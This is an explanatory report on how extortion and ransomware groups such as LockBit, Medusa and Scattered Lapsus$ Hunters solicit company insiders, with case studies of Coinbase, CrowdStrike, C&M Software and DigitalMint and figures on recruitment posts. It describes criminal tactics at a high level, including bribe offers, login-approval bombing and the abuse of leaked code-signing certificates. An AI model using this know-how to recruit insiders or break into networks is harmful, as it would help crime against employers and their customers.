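The board's list of arrests includes nobody accused of selling Lapsus$ access to their employer. If Microsoft is right that some employees did so, the police may not have noticed them, or their employers may have dealt with them quietly.

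### Technical secrets as leverage

Most extortionists want money, which a victim can pay secretly, but Lapsus$ made demands that Nvidia could only have met in public. Removing the mining limit would have annoyed the gamers the limit was meant to help and shown other criminals that Nvidia gives in. The second demand was even harder to accept, because Nvidia would have had to give away its driver code permanently in exchange for a promise not to leak its hardware designs, from people who had already boasted of keeping copies.

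The group's plans also conflicted, because if Nvidia had removed the limit, nobody would have needed to pay $1 million for a way round it. This looks more like improvisation than a business plan. Unit 42 thought Lapsus$ cared more about notoriety than money, while ReliaQuest suspected that the interest in mining was ultimately financial. The group itself said it was only after profit, though its members may have had different motives.

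Still, the Nvidia case shows why someone might steal technical secrets even from a company that refuses to pay. The thief could instead offer miners a way around the limit, which they had an obvious use for, whereas a stolen customer database is useful mainly to fraudsters. Finding a buyer was apparently difficult. EA didn't pay the $28 million, Nvidia didn't meet the deadline, and the FBI was not aware of Lapsus$ selling any stolen data.

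The harm from a leak depends on what was stolen. Microsoft played down the theft of its source code because its security doesn't rely on keeping code secret. The files stolen from Nvidia, however, included two code-signing certificates, which a company uses to prove that a program comes from it and which are useful to anyone who has a copy. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, but Windows would still install drivers signed with them. Other criminals were soon using them to pass off malware as Nvidia's software.

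## What do ransomware groups offer employees?

Lapsus$ offered payment in its best-known advertisement but did not state an amount. Journalists and researchers recorded four other solicitations between 2021 and 2025 in more detail. The LockBit and Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters gangs appealed to anyone who saw their messages, while an email scammer and a recruiter for Medusa wrote to people they had chosen.

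### LockBit's wallpaper

LockBit, a ransomware-as-a-service operation, launched LockBit 2.0, a new version of its program, in June 2021. After encrypting a computer, the program replaced the desktop wallpaper with a notice. The notice consisted of payment instructions and a recruitment advertisement that began "Would you like to earn millions of dollars?"

*LockBit Ransomware Recruiting Insiders to Breach Corporate Networks* (2021), from the security news site BleepingComputer, printed the text of a notice in which LockBit promised insiders millions. LockBit wanted logins for remote desktop, VPN or company email, and also offered to send a "virus" for the reader to run on any computer at work. It gave a contact address on Tox, an encrypted messaging program, and promised that it would never learn the reader's real name. It offered no deposit or any other reason to believe that it would pay.

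LockBit advertised for help getting into corporate networks on computers it had just encrypted. BleepingComputer found this a strange place to advertise and guessed that the gang was after outside IT consultants, who would see the notice while helping a victim recover. This is plausible, because a consultant may have logins for several clients and the notice asked for access to "any company".

Ordinary employees would also have seen the notice on the wallpaper because, according to Trend Micro's *LockBit Resurfaces With Version 2.0 Ransomware Detections in Chile, Italy, Taiwan, UK*, the program used the network's own management system to spread to every Windows machine. Their company had already been attacked, so they had little left to sell there, but some would later change jobs. News stories that reproduced the notice probably reached far more people than the wallpaper did. Nobody has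 reported who replied, if anyone did.

BleepingComputer and Trend Micro both thought LockBit wanted to cut out access brokers. An employee who gave LockBit a VPN login would have been selling much the same thing as a broker, so the prices gangs offered brokers suggest how loosely LockBit was using the word "millions". KrebsOnSecurity compared LockBit's notice with a forum post in which BlackMatter, a new gang that summer, offered $3,000 to $100,000 for access to a corporate network. The company had to have revenue above $100 million and between 500 and 15,000 computers. BlackMatter would check the access before deciding whether to take it, and sellers could negotiate other terms.

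### The DemonWare emails

On 12 August 2021, Abnormal Security, an email filtering firm, blocked messages inviting employees to infect their own companies. HKCERT's *Suspect arrested in 'ransom your employer' criminal scheme* gives the subject line as "Partnership affiliate offer". The sender claimed ties to the group behind DemonWare, a ransomware program that had been around for a few years. The sender promised $1 million in bitcoin, or 40% of an expected $2.5 million ransom, to anyone who ran it on a company computer or Windows server. The emails gave an Outlook address and a Telegram username for replies.

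*Nigerian Ransomware* (Hassold, 2021) describes a five-day Telegram conversation between the sender and Abnormal Security's researchers, who posed as a fictitious employee. The sender answered their first message within half an hour and asked whether the employee could access the company's server. When the researchers said yes, the sender supplied two download links for a file called "Walletconnect (1).exe", which the researchers confirmed was ransomware.

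The sender then said he hoped to charge the company $250,000, a tenth of the figure in the email. When the researchers mentioned that their fictitious employer had annual revenue of $50 million, he lowered the demand to $120,000. If the 40% still applied, the employee's share had fallen from $1 million to $48,000.

The sender repeatedly assured the employee that he would not get caught, because the ransomware would encrypt everything on the server, including any security-camera footage. He also told the employee to delete the program afterwards and empty the recycle bin. Hassold concluded that the sender knew little about how investigators examine a computer. The sender said he had written the ransomware himself in Python, but the code was free to download from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

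He found his targets, all senior executives, on LinkedIn. He originally planned to take over their accounts by sending them phishing emails, and turned to bribery only after that failed. Executives were an odd choice to bribe, since they presumably have more to lose and less need of the money than most employees.

When the researchers said they were worried he might cheat them, he tried to reassure them by telling them who he was. He said he lived in Nigeria and was building an African social network, joked that he was the next Mark Zuckerberg, and sent a link to his LinkedIn profile, which showed his full name. He later deleted these messages, but the researchers had kept screenshots.

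Nigerian police arrested a 23-year-old man that November. An anonymous investigator who had examined his devices told KrebsOnSecurity that the man had only about $2,000, which he had recently stolen from other scammers. According to the suspect, nobody took up the offer for almost a week after he began sending the emails, but he received thousands of inquiries from interested people once his name appeared in the news. That number reached KrebsOnSecurity secondhand through the investigator, and some of those who wrote may have been curious, joking, or hoping to copy the scheme, rather than employees willing to take part.

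### Medusa and the BBC

In July 2025 a stranger called "Syndicate" messaged Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, on the encrypted chat app Signal and offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his PC. Tidy, who recounts the exchange in *'You'll never need to work again'*, consulted a senior editor and then played along.

Syn wanted Tidy's login details and security code so that Syn's team could get into the BBC's network, steal data or install malware, and demand a ransom in bitcoin. When Tidy said he might be interested and asked how it worked, Syn raised the offer to 25% of the ransom and said the team would ask for 1% of the BBC's total revenue. Syn expected a ransom in the tens of millions, so Tidy's share would have been millions. Syn seems to have raised the offer to close the deal, since Tidy had not refused anything. NCC Group (2026), a security company, writes instead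 that the offer went up when the first approach failed.

Syn claimed to be a "reach out manager" for Medusa and its only English speaker. As evidence that such deals worked, Syn named two companies attacked that year, a British healthcare firm and an American emergency-services provider, and said insiders had helped with both attacks. Tidy did not confirm either story. The Tesla recruiter had told similar stories in 2020.

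Tidy asked for proof that he wasn't talking to children or to someone trying to entrap him. Syn sent the address of Medusa's dark web site and invited him to contact the group through its Tox account. Syn had also proudly sent him the US government's public warning about Medusa.

Syn offered a "trust payment" of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, to show that the group would pay. Tidy was to receive at least this amount once he had handed over his login. Syn sent him a link to Medusa's recruitment page on a criminal forum, where he could start the process. Tidy never tested the arrangement, which resembled the escrow offered to the Tesla employee and had the same weakness, because the criminals had chosen the website.

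Syn then asked Tidy many questions about the BBC's network, sent him code to run on his work laptop, and asked him to report the output. The gang wanted to see what his account could reach before planning the next step. It had apparently chosen him because it assumed he was technical and had high-level access, which he did not have. Tidy is still not entirely sure Syn knew he was a reporter rather than one of the BBC's IT or security staff.

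After three days Tidy decided to stop and speak to the BBC's security team. It was a Sunday, so he stalled until the next morning. Syn reminded him about the beach in the Bahamas and gave him until midnight on Monday. Then his phone began receiving requests to confirm a BBC login, about one a minute.

Lapsus$ had used the same technique. If Tidy had accepted a request, the gang would have got into his account without paying him anything. The BBC disconnected him from all its systems as a precaution. That evening Syn apologised, said the team had been "testing" the BBC's login page, and told him the deal was still open. When Tidy did not reply for a few days, Syn deleted the Signal account.

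The DemonWare sender tried to trick people before offering them money, while Syn's team used the reverse order. Both used bribery as one of several methods against the same person.

### Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters

Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters appeared in August 2025. KrebsOnSecurity's *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (2025) describes it as a merger of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, a data-theft group active since 2020. The three groups' members come from many of the same chat channels in a mostly English-speaking criminal community called the Com. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters was best known for tricking employees by phone into connecting a malicious app to their company's Salesforce account, where many firms keep customer records. It then threatened to publish data from three dozen companies, including Toyota, FedEx and Disney.

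Unit 42 (2025) recorded the group advertising for insiders on Telegram on 5 October 2025. Six days later, the group announced that it was stopping until 2026, but by 20 November it was back with a new channel and another call for insiders.

According to ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2025), the November call required the employer to have revenue of at least $500 million and excluded healthcare and companies in Russia, China, North Korea or Belarus. The group preferred the same four kinds of employer that Lapsus$ had listed in March 2022, including telecoms companies and call centres, so it may have reused the old advertisement. Another post widened the search to sectors such as insurance, finance, car manufacturing and hotels.

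Insiders could offer a connection through a VPN, AnyDesk, or Citrix, a program that lets staff use their work desktop remotely. CYFIRMA's *Resurgence of Scattered Lapsus$ hunters* (2026) reports a 25% commission for a computer joined to Active Directory, which manages accounts and machines on a Windows network. The commission for access to a cloud service such as Okta, Azure or Amazon's AWS was 10%. The October advertisement listed its rates for initial access separately from its appeal to employees, so the rates probably applied to access brokers too.

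Surprisingly, the group offered less for a company's main AWS account than for one Windows computer, possibly because it was then launching its own ransomware, ShinySp1d3r. Unit 42 says ShinySp1d3r worked only on Windows, and an attacker needs a foothold in Active Directory to spread such a program.

The call spread on social media just as CrowdStrike, a large security firm, confirmed that it had dismissed an employee for giving the group screenshots of internal systems. The group tried to reassure other potential recruits. According to CYFIRMA, it said its informants would remain undiscovered and blamed the CrowdStrike case on a failed insider attempt. The group had no obvious way to guarantee that informants would stay hidden, since it could not control whether their employers found them.

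No breach has been publicly traced to the November appeal for insiders. The group could carry on without a response because its phone calls to employees were working well.

### What the offers have in common

| | Channel | Request | Offer | Proof of good faith | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit 2.0 (2021) | Wallpaper on encrypted computers | Logins, or running a file | "Millions of dollars" | None | Unknown |
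| DemonWare emails (2021) | Email, then Telegram | Running ransomware on a computer or server | 40%, or $1 million | The sender's own LinkedIn profile | No takers for almost a week; later an arrest |
| Medusa and the BBC (2025) | Signal | Login and security code | 15%, then 25% | Promised deposit of 0.5 bitcoin | Tidy told his employer |
| Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (2025) | Public Telegram channel | Remote access | 25% or 10% | None beyond reassurance | No known breach |

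Everyone except LockBit offered a percentage, because a recruiter who promises a share of the ransom pays nothing unless the victim pays first, and can promise a large sum without having any money. The DemonWare sender promised $1 million when he apparently had about $2,000. NCC Group argues that rich gangs such as Medusa can afford to tempt insiders while smaller ones often can't, but this is true only of deposits and fixed fees.

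The insider also has to take the recruiter's word for the size of the ransom, because the victim and the gang usually negotiate in private. The insider's share has to come out of someone else's income. BleepingComputer put affiliates' usual cut at 70% to 80% of the ransom, so an affiliate who gave an insider 25% of the ransom would give up about a third of that cut.

All four recruiters promised secrecy, but their promises would have done little to hide an insider from the employer. LockBit offered anonymity in the sense that the gang wouldn't know the insider's name, but the employer could still look up whose login the attackers had used. Syn said the team would delete the chat, but Tidy took screenshots of it. The DemonWare sender had also deleted messages, which didn't keep that conversation secret either.

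Promises of wealth were vaguest when the recruiter knew least about the reader. LockBit only mentioned millions, while Syn, who knew that Tidy worked for the BBC, asked whether it really paid him very much and told him that he would never need to work again. Rapid7's *When the Call Comes from Inside* (2025) describes this as deliberate pressure on people who are short of money or feel undervalued. Syn seems to have been guessing at what might work, since nothing in Tidy's account suggests that the gang knew anything about his finances.

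### Mass appeals and personal offers

A public advertisement costs almost nothing and can reach employees the group would never have thought to contact. Readers have to make the first contact, which probably screens out most people who aren't serious. The group can also set conditions, as Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters did with its minimum revenue requirement. But companies can read the advertisement too, and the group doesn't know who will answer or what access they will have.

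A personal approach lets the recruiter choose the company and the job, ask what the employee can access, and raise the offer or answer doubts. The recruiter can also set deadlines and harass someone who hesitates, as happened to Tidy. This takes days of work for each target, who may turn out to be a journalist. The DemonWare emails were only partly personal, because the sender picked his targets by name but sent a number of them the same offer, and negotiated only with those who replied.

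Outsiders can read mass appeals but not the private replies to them. Personal approaches usually stay hidden unless the recipient reports them, as Tidy and the Tesla employee did. The DemonWare negotiation became public because researchers were posing as the employee.

### Who is making the offer?

An employee who gets such an offer has little way to tell who sent it. The DemonWare sender claimed ties to a group, but he could have downloaded the ransomware for free without any. Syn may have worked for Medusa's operators, for an affiliate, or for neither. Knowing the address of Medusa's site proved little, since other people could find it. A reply from the group's own Tox account would have been better evidence, but Tidy does not report asking for one. The source is clearest for LockBit's wallpaper, because the notice was built into the gang's own program.

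The question became much harder to answer for Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters after arrests in autumn 2026. On 29 September the FBI and Dutch police announced the arrest of a man who had left prison earlier that year after a previous hacking conviction. ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026) reported that he would stay in custody. The second suspect was "Rey", one of three administrators of the Telegram channel that had carried the call for insiders. In November 2025, KrebsOnSecurity had traced him to Amman, Jordan, where he was living at age 16. *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement* (Greig, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Jordanian police detained him on 28 September and that he was helping the FBI find other members.

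The two men had allegedly been fighting for control of ShinyHunters, whose name the police and press mostly used by then. Marchive (2026), in *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* for the French news site LeMagIT, was more sceptical of Rey's position and described him as the leader of a group that was trying to claim the ShinyHunters brand. The FBI linked ShinyHunters to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in extortion payments, according to Ticong (2026), in *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches*. A share of its ransoms would have been worth more than a share of the original Lapsus$ group's, because the FBI knew of no one who had paid that group.

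The arrests disrupted the group but did not end it. Its leak site went offline, and within days someone was using the name on Telegram and promising to revive an old criminal forum. ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026) summarises an attempt by the security firm Cyble to tell the real group from impostors. Cyble judged that two of the new personas were fake. One posed as Rey while reporting Rey's detention, and advertised a ransomware programme that would pay affiliates 80%. The other ran a Telegram channel called "Scattered Lapsus Hunters". Both mostly offered old stolen data or made unconfirmed claims.

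Cyble thinks the real ShinyHunters is behind a leak site that opened on 23 November, because its operators signed their messages with cryptographic keys the group had used since 2020. The operators say they will now use only their account on Exploit, the forum whose escrow service the Tesla recruiter had recommended. Okta has linked callers once associated with ShinyHunters to another leak site, INCEPTION, but The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed who runs it.

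An employee who answered one of these people in October 2026 could easily have sent a password to an impostor with no ransom to share. Employees who relied on the group's promise of secrecy may even have been writing to law enforcement, which, according to Cyble, was operating Rey's accounts by 28 September.

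## Which employees have said yes, and what did it cost?

Insiders helped criminals in four cases that became public in 2025 and 2026. They were support agents who dealt with Coinbase's customers, someone with access to CrowdStrike's systems, an IT worker at a Brazilian payments company, and a negotiator who bargained on behalf of ransomware victims.

The evidence is much better for some of these cases than for others. A US court has sentenced the negotiator, and the Brazilian worker has confessed to the police. Most of the detail about the Coinbase bribes comes from people suing over the theft. In the CrowdStrike case, the only source for the offer of money is the gang itself.

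### Coinbase's support agents

On 11 May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, received an email from a stranger who claimed to have customer account information and internal documents about its customer-service systems, and who wanted money to keep them private. Four days later, Coinbase (2025) said in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the sender seemed to have got the information by paying several contractors or employees.

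Coinbase (2025) said the criminals had offered cash to overseas support agents, and that a small group of agents had copied data from its customer support tools. The data covered less than 1% of the customers who make a transaction in a given month. According to a notice to Maine's attorney general, reported by LexisNexis, the theft affected 69,461 people and was caused by "insider wrongdoing".

Looking up customers was the agents' job, so they could copy the records without letting anyone into Coinbase's network.

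The criminals probably planned to use the data for fraud before they tried extortion. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* reports Coinbase's view that they meant to pose as the company and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. Knowing a customer's personal details makes a scam call much more convincing. Months before the email, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT complained in a post, quoted by Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the industry, that scammers were taking tens of millions of dollars a month from Coinbase users. Nobody has established how much of that money the bribed agents helped to steal.

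The criminals demanded $20 million in the email. Coinbase refused to pay and set up a reward fund of the same size for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It also promised to reimburse customers who had sent money to the scammers.

Value the Markets' *Coinbase said cyber crooks stole customer information and demanded $20 million ransom* reports that Coinbase estimated the cost of repairs and reimbursements at $180 million to $400 million. Later figures of $307 million (Atlas21's *India*, 2026) and $355 million (CryptoSlate's *Coinbase claims arrest in the $355 million insider extortion scheme*) fall within that range. Even the low estimate is nine times the $20 million ransom Coinbase refused to pay, but refusing was not necessarily a mistake. Paying would not have returned the money customers had already lost, and the criminals could have kept a copy of the data and gone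 on using it.

#### When did Coinbase find out?

According to the notice in Maine, the breach happened in December 2024 and Coinbase discovered it in May 2025. But Coinbase told the SEC that it had already caught support agents looking at data they had no business reason to see, dismissed them and stepped up its fraud monitoring, according to *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025). The simplest explanation for the difference is that Coinbase noticed individual agents misbehaving but did not realise how much data had been taken until the email arrived.

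Security researchers also objected to the December date. One said, in a post that White shared, that criminals had ongoing access through several insiders. The post included part of a customer's record with dates from 7 to 10 February 2025. If the record is genuine, someone was still copying data more than a month after the official date of the breach.

#### What the lawsuit alleges

The agents at the centre of the lawsuit worked for TaskUs, a Texas company that runs customer support for technology firms from low-wage countries. In September 2025 lawyers for Coinbase's customers filed an amended complaint, which Fortune (2025) described. They allege that an employee at the TaskUs centre in Indore, India, started stealing records in September 2024 and agreed to sell them to the hackers. The records included bank details and Social Security numbers. The plaintiffs are seeking damages from TaskUs,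 so they have a reason to make the scheme sound large and the company careless.

Brave New Coin, citing court documents, puts the price at up to $2,500 per person. CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K* reports an allegation that TaskUs staff received a total of more than half a million dollars. But TaskUs said that only two people were involved, according to ARY News' *Coinbase support agent arrested in India for aiding hackers in data breach*.

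These figures are hard to reconcile. Half a million dollars would have paid 200 people $2,500 each, or two people $250,000 each. The criminals may have paid the same agents many times, or one of the figures is wrong. Even $2,500 would have been more than six months' pay for the agents, who reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year.

On 26 December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former customer service agent (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). Armstrong said there would be more arrests. Hyderabad is not the city in the complaint, so the police may have arrested someone the plaintiffs had not identified.

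### CrowdStrike's screenshots

CrowdStrike sells software that detects intruders on its customers' computers, so access to its network would be valuable to almost any extortion group. In November 2025 Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted pictures of CrowdStrike's internal systems on Telegram.

CrowdStrike confirmed only part of the story, telling SecurityWeek that it had "identified and terminated a suspicious insider" the month before, after an internal investigation found that he had shared pictures of his screen with someone outside the company. It said that nobody had compromised its systems, that its customers had stayed protected, and that it had given the case to law enforcement. CrowdStrike did not say what the man's job was, and SecurityWeek noted that he might have been a contractor or a business partner's employee, though Unit 42 and many news reports call him an employee.

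Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters told the news site BleepingComputer that it had offered the insider $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. According to The Stack, the group also claimed that he had handed over authentication cookies for the company's single sign-on system, which lets staff reach many programs with one login. The group said CrowdStrike caught him before it could use the cookies. The hackers who broke into EA in 2021 had used cookies of this kind.

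Information Age reported that CrowdStrike called the hackers' claims "false". The hackers had also claimed to have broken in through Gainsight, a supplier whose software connects to Salesforce. But the group's own story about the insider ends without an intrusion, so the two sides agree on the most important question. It is unclear whether he handed over the cookies or received any money. The group spoke of an offer and an agreement, but it had little reason to pay because it had got nothing it could use.

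The screenshots appeared only after CrowdStrike had dismissed the employee. The group could no longer use him to get in, but it could still use the pictures to embarrass a well-known security company. It could also use them to show other employees that somebody had said yes, although those employees would also see that he had lost his job.

### C&M Software and the theft from Brazilian banks

The Brazilian case was a theft from banks, with no ransom demand. It is included here because the criminals recruited an insider much as an extortion group would, and the police and press have described the recruitment in unusual detail.

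C&M Software connects banks and smaller financial companies to Brazil's central bank so they can use Pix, an instant payment system. About three-quarters of Brazilians use Pix, according to The Gleaner's *Police in Brazil arrest suspect over $100M banking hack* (2025). The insider was a 48-year-old IT worker who had been at C&M since 2022. Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025) describes him as outsourced staff, which would mean he was a contractor working for a contractor to the banks.

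#### Two payments by motorcycle courier

A report by the Brazilian security firm Apura, published by Latin America's internet registry (LACNIC, 2025), reconstructs the scheme from press coverage and the worker's statement to the police. In March 2025 a man approached the worker at a bar in São Paulo and offered him money for his work login, which he sold for 5,000 reais. A motorcycle courier brought the cash and collected the login details.

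In May the gang paid him another 10,000 reais, again in cash by courier, to type commands into C&M's systems from his own computer. He got his instructions through the note-taking app Notion and spoke to four people by phone, changing phones every 15 days. Greig reports in *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* that his tasks included creating new accounts and switching on remote access, and puts the two payments at about $2,700 in total.

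Kriuchkov's group spent two weeks arguing with the Tesla employee about who would pay first. The Brazilian gang avoided this problem by first buying only the worker's password and paying on the spot, so neither side had to trust the other with much. Selling the password was already a crime, which gave the worker less reason to refuse the second job.

#### The night of 30 June

The gang waited until the early hours of a Monday, when few people would be watching, then sent money out of the reserve accounts that financial institutions keep at the central bank to settle payments with one another. The largest known victim was BMP, which provides banking services to other financial firms. Between 2:03 and 7:04 a.m., the thieves made 166 transfers from BMP's account to 29 companies and 79 individuals, and took 541 million reais.

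Apura thinks the gang had found the keys and certificates that C&M held for its clients, and so could sign payments as if the banks had ordered them. The Pix system would have accepted these payments because it does not check for fraud itself and relies on the sending bank to have done so. This part is Apura's reconstruction, since C&M has not published a technical account. If it is correct, a junior worker's login led to a way to spend several banks' money.

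BMP learned of the theft at 4 a.m., when an employee of another bank phoned to ask about a transfer of 18 million reais that had just arrived. It alerted C&M an hour later and stopped the transfers at about 7 a.m. Two cryptocurrency platforms had noticed unusual buying at 12:18 a.m., almost two hours before the first transfer from BMP, so the gang had probably started with another institution's money.

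The central bank then disconnected C&M, which disrupted Pix at nearly 300 institutions. It also suspended seven financial companies suspected of receiving the stolen money. The institutions, rather than their customers, bore the loss. Early estimates ranged from 400 million to 4 billion reais. By October the federal police had put the loss at 813 million reais ($151 million, according to The Brazilian Report).

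#### Was he bribed or tricked?

C&M blamed "social engineering" and said its systems had no technical flaw. But the company also said that a man who claimed to be connected to hackers had promised the worker a financial benefit. A worker who sells a password to a self-declared associate of hackers is a recruited insider, even if he doesn't know how they will use it.

The gang may have had cheaper options than recruiting an employee. Apura found 32 leaked C&M logins in its own database, apparently including administrators' passwords, though it did not know whether any of them still worked. But the employee also typed commands in May on the gang's instructions, and the gang could not have replaced that help with a leaked password alone.

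São Paulo police arrested the worker on 3 July. He admitted selling his access, but no verdict has been reported. On 30 October the federal police made a second round of arrests under 26 warrants, according to Grecchi (2025), in *Operação dá novo golpe nas finanças do PCC*. They arrested 19 people, and police in Spain and Argentina detained suspects. Investigators said the gang had launched the theft from a hotel room in Brasília, in the building closest to the president's residence.

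### DigitalMint and Sygnia

DigitalMint and Sygnia are firms that companies hire after a ransomware attack. Three men who worked for them also attacked companies as affiliates of BlackCat, a ransomware-as-a-service operation with more than 1,000 victims. One of the three, Angelo Martino, committed a separate crime by betraying his employer's clients.

#### The negotiator

Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint. Between April and September 2023, he handled the cases of five clients whom BlackCat was extorting, and secretly told the attackers how much the clients were willing to pay and how much their insurance would cover. The attackers paid him for this, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*.

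CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* quotes from the chats in the court records. In the chat that a hotel or hospitality client could see, Martino, the negotiator, said the client had little money and offered $1 million. He had privately told the attackers to keep refusing and promised to find out the most the client would pay. The attacker replied that the gang knew how much the company could afford and told it to contact its insurer. The client paid almost $16.5 million.

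The other four clients were a nonprofit that paid nearly $26.8 million, a financial services company that paid nearly $25.7 million, and two that paid $6.1 million and $213,000. Together the five paid $75.3 million. Martino did not cause all of that loss, because BlackCat had already attacked these companies and some of them would presumably have paid something even with an honest negotiator. The hospitality client's $1 million was an opening offer, so he cost that client at most the difference between $1 million and the final price, and probably less.

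Unlike most insiders, Martino was useful at the end of an attack. The victims brought him in after the break-in and told him what the criminals most wanted to know.

DigitalMint says it knew nothing about this. It had run background checks, and Martino used separate channels that only he and BlackCat's people could see. In April 2025, about a year and a half after the last of the five clients had paid, the Justice Department told the firm that he was under investigation, and the firm dismissed him. CyberScoop reports from court records that he was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. BlackCat may therefore not have had to corrupt an honest employee.

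#### The attackers

The other two men were Kevin Martin, who joined DigitalMint as a negotiator after the conspiracy had begun, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at Sygnia. From April 2023 they and Martino used BlackCat's ransomware against five more companies. They agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

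The targets were a medical device maker in Florida, a drug company in Maryland, a drone maker in Virginia, and an engineering firm and a doctor's office in California. Daily Security Review's *Sygnia Responder, DigitalMint Negotiator Sentenced for BlackCat Role* reports that the men demanded between $300,000 and $10 million. Only the device maker paid, and its payment of about $1.2 million would have left each man with roughly $320,000 after BlackCat's cut. The attack on the doctor's office led to a leak of patients' data.

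In these five attacks, the men look more like ordinary affiliates than recruited insiders. Prosecutors emphasised the skills the men had learned in the security industry, and did not say they had used access from their jobs to get into the victims' networks. Counting them as bribed employees would overstate how often extortion groups recruit insiders.

#### The sentences

Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to interfere with commerce by extortion. On 30 April 2026, a federal court in Florida sentenced each to four years in prison. Goldberg had tried to flee abroad, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries.

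Martino pleaded guilty to the same charge in April 2026. In July the court sentenced him to 70 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Investigators have seized $10 million in assets from him, including cryptocurrency, a food truck and a fishing boat. The court set a hearing for 17 September to decide how much he must repay. His sentence is seven times as long as Kriuchkov's, which seems reasonable because the Tesla plot failed, while Martino's clients lost millions.

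### How the cases compare

| | Insider | Payment to the insider | Harm | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Outsourced support agents | Up to $2,500 each (alleged) | $180 million to $400 million (company's estimate) | Company caught some agents; extortion email followed |
| CrowdStrike | Role not disclosed | $25,000 offered (group's claim) | Published screenshots | Internal investigation |
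| C&M Software | Junior IT worker | About $2,700 | $151 million stolen | Phone call from another bank |
| DigitalMint | Ransomware negotiator | Not disclosed; $10 million in assets seized | Clients paid $75.3 million | Federal investigation |

None of the insiders is known to have been an executive or a senior administrator. The support agents and the Brazilian worker had fairly low-level jobs. Martino was an experienced professional, but he too was valuable for the cases his employer gave him rather than for his rank.

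In three of the four cases, someone other than the insider's direct employer suffered most. TaskUs employed agents who handled Coinbase's records, C&M could move its clients' money, and DigitalMint's clients gave it confidential information. Coinbase and the Brazilian banks could not have known these workers as well as they knew their own staff, and had less say over their pay. CrowdStrike might be a fourth case if its insider turns out to have been a contractor.

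Dividing the harm by the bribe can overstate how much criminals gain from paying an insider. In Brazil the gang stole about 54,000 times what it paid the worker, but it also needed people who understood the payment system, accounts to receive the money, and a way to turn it into cryptocurrency. It lost part of the proceeds when companies blocked transfers. At Coinbase, the harm is a cost to the company, and nobody knows how much of it the criminals received.

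Martino seems to have made far more than the others, although the $10 million may include his share of the device maker's ransom and any rise in the value of his cryptocurrency. He could see what each victim paid, so the gang could not easily lie to him about it, and without his help it would have had to guess how much to demand. The Brazilian worker sold his password for a fixed price and apparently had no claim to the proceeds. A quarter of them, the share that Medusa's recruiter offered Tidy, would have been about 200 million reais.

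## How common is insider recruitment?

The public knows about the bribed workers at Coinbase and C&M Software because their employers or the police found them. Other employees may have taken money without anyone noticing. Security firms have tried to measure recruitment by counting posts on criminal forums and chat channels, and by surveying companies and workers about offers. The results vary enormously, with one firm counting 41 posts for 2025 and another counting 91,321.

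### Counting posts

The larger figure comes from Flashpoint's *Insider Threats* (2026). The posts came from 17,612 authors in 10,475 channels, many of them on Telegram. The posts include general talk about insiders as well as attempts to recruit them and offers of their services.

The total also seems to include many repeated posts. In two later months for which Flashpoint counted unique posts separately, only about one post in ten was unique. TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* (2026) reports 12,653 posts for July 2026, of which 1,132 were unique. Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* (2026) gives 9,731 for October, of which 927 were unique. Flashpoint also gives an average of 1,162 posts a month, but 91,321 posts in a year would be about 7,600 a month. The average fits a smaller set of 12,783 posts, which Flashpoint considered notable for their detail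 or their target, if they cover the 11 months to late November.

Flashpoint picked out 15 of the October posts as notable, apparently by a much stricter standard than it used for 2025. Seven were attempts to recruit an insider, and the other eight advertised an insider's services.

Intel 471 counted the 41 posts. According to Help Net Security, 19 of the posters wanted an insider and 14 claimed to have one. Three more claimed insider access, three claimed to have data from an insider, and two claimed to be insiders. Intel 471 analysed 85 records for a separate report in October 2026. Pogorelec reports that recruitment accounted for 45 of them and claims of insider capability for 15, while 12 advertised services that an insider would carry out. The rest included offers of data, a guide to recruiting and a complaint.

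BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web* reports the smallest count, 25 unique dark web posts seeking insiders over 12 months. NordStellar, a firm that monitors criminal sites, found the posts. Many were aimed at staff of social media or cryptocurrency companies.

| Counted by | What was counted | Period | Total | Seeking an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | All insider-related posts, with repeats and discussion | 2025 | 91,321 | No separate figure |
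| Flashpoint, via TechRadar | Unique posts | July 2026 | 1,132 | Less than a quarter |
| Flashpoint | Unique posts | October 2026 | 927 | 7 of the 15 notable posts |
| Intel 471 | Insider-related posts | 2025 | 41 | 19 |
| Intel 471 | Records in its October 2026 report | No period given | 85 | 45 |
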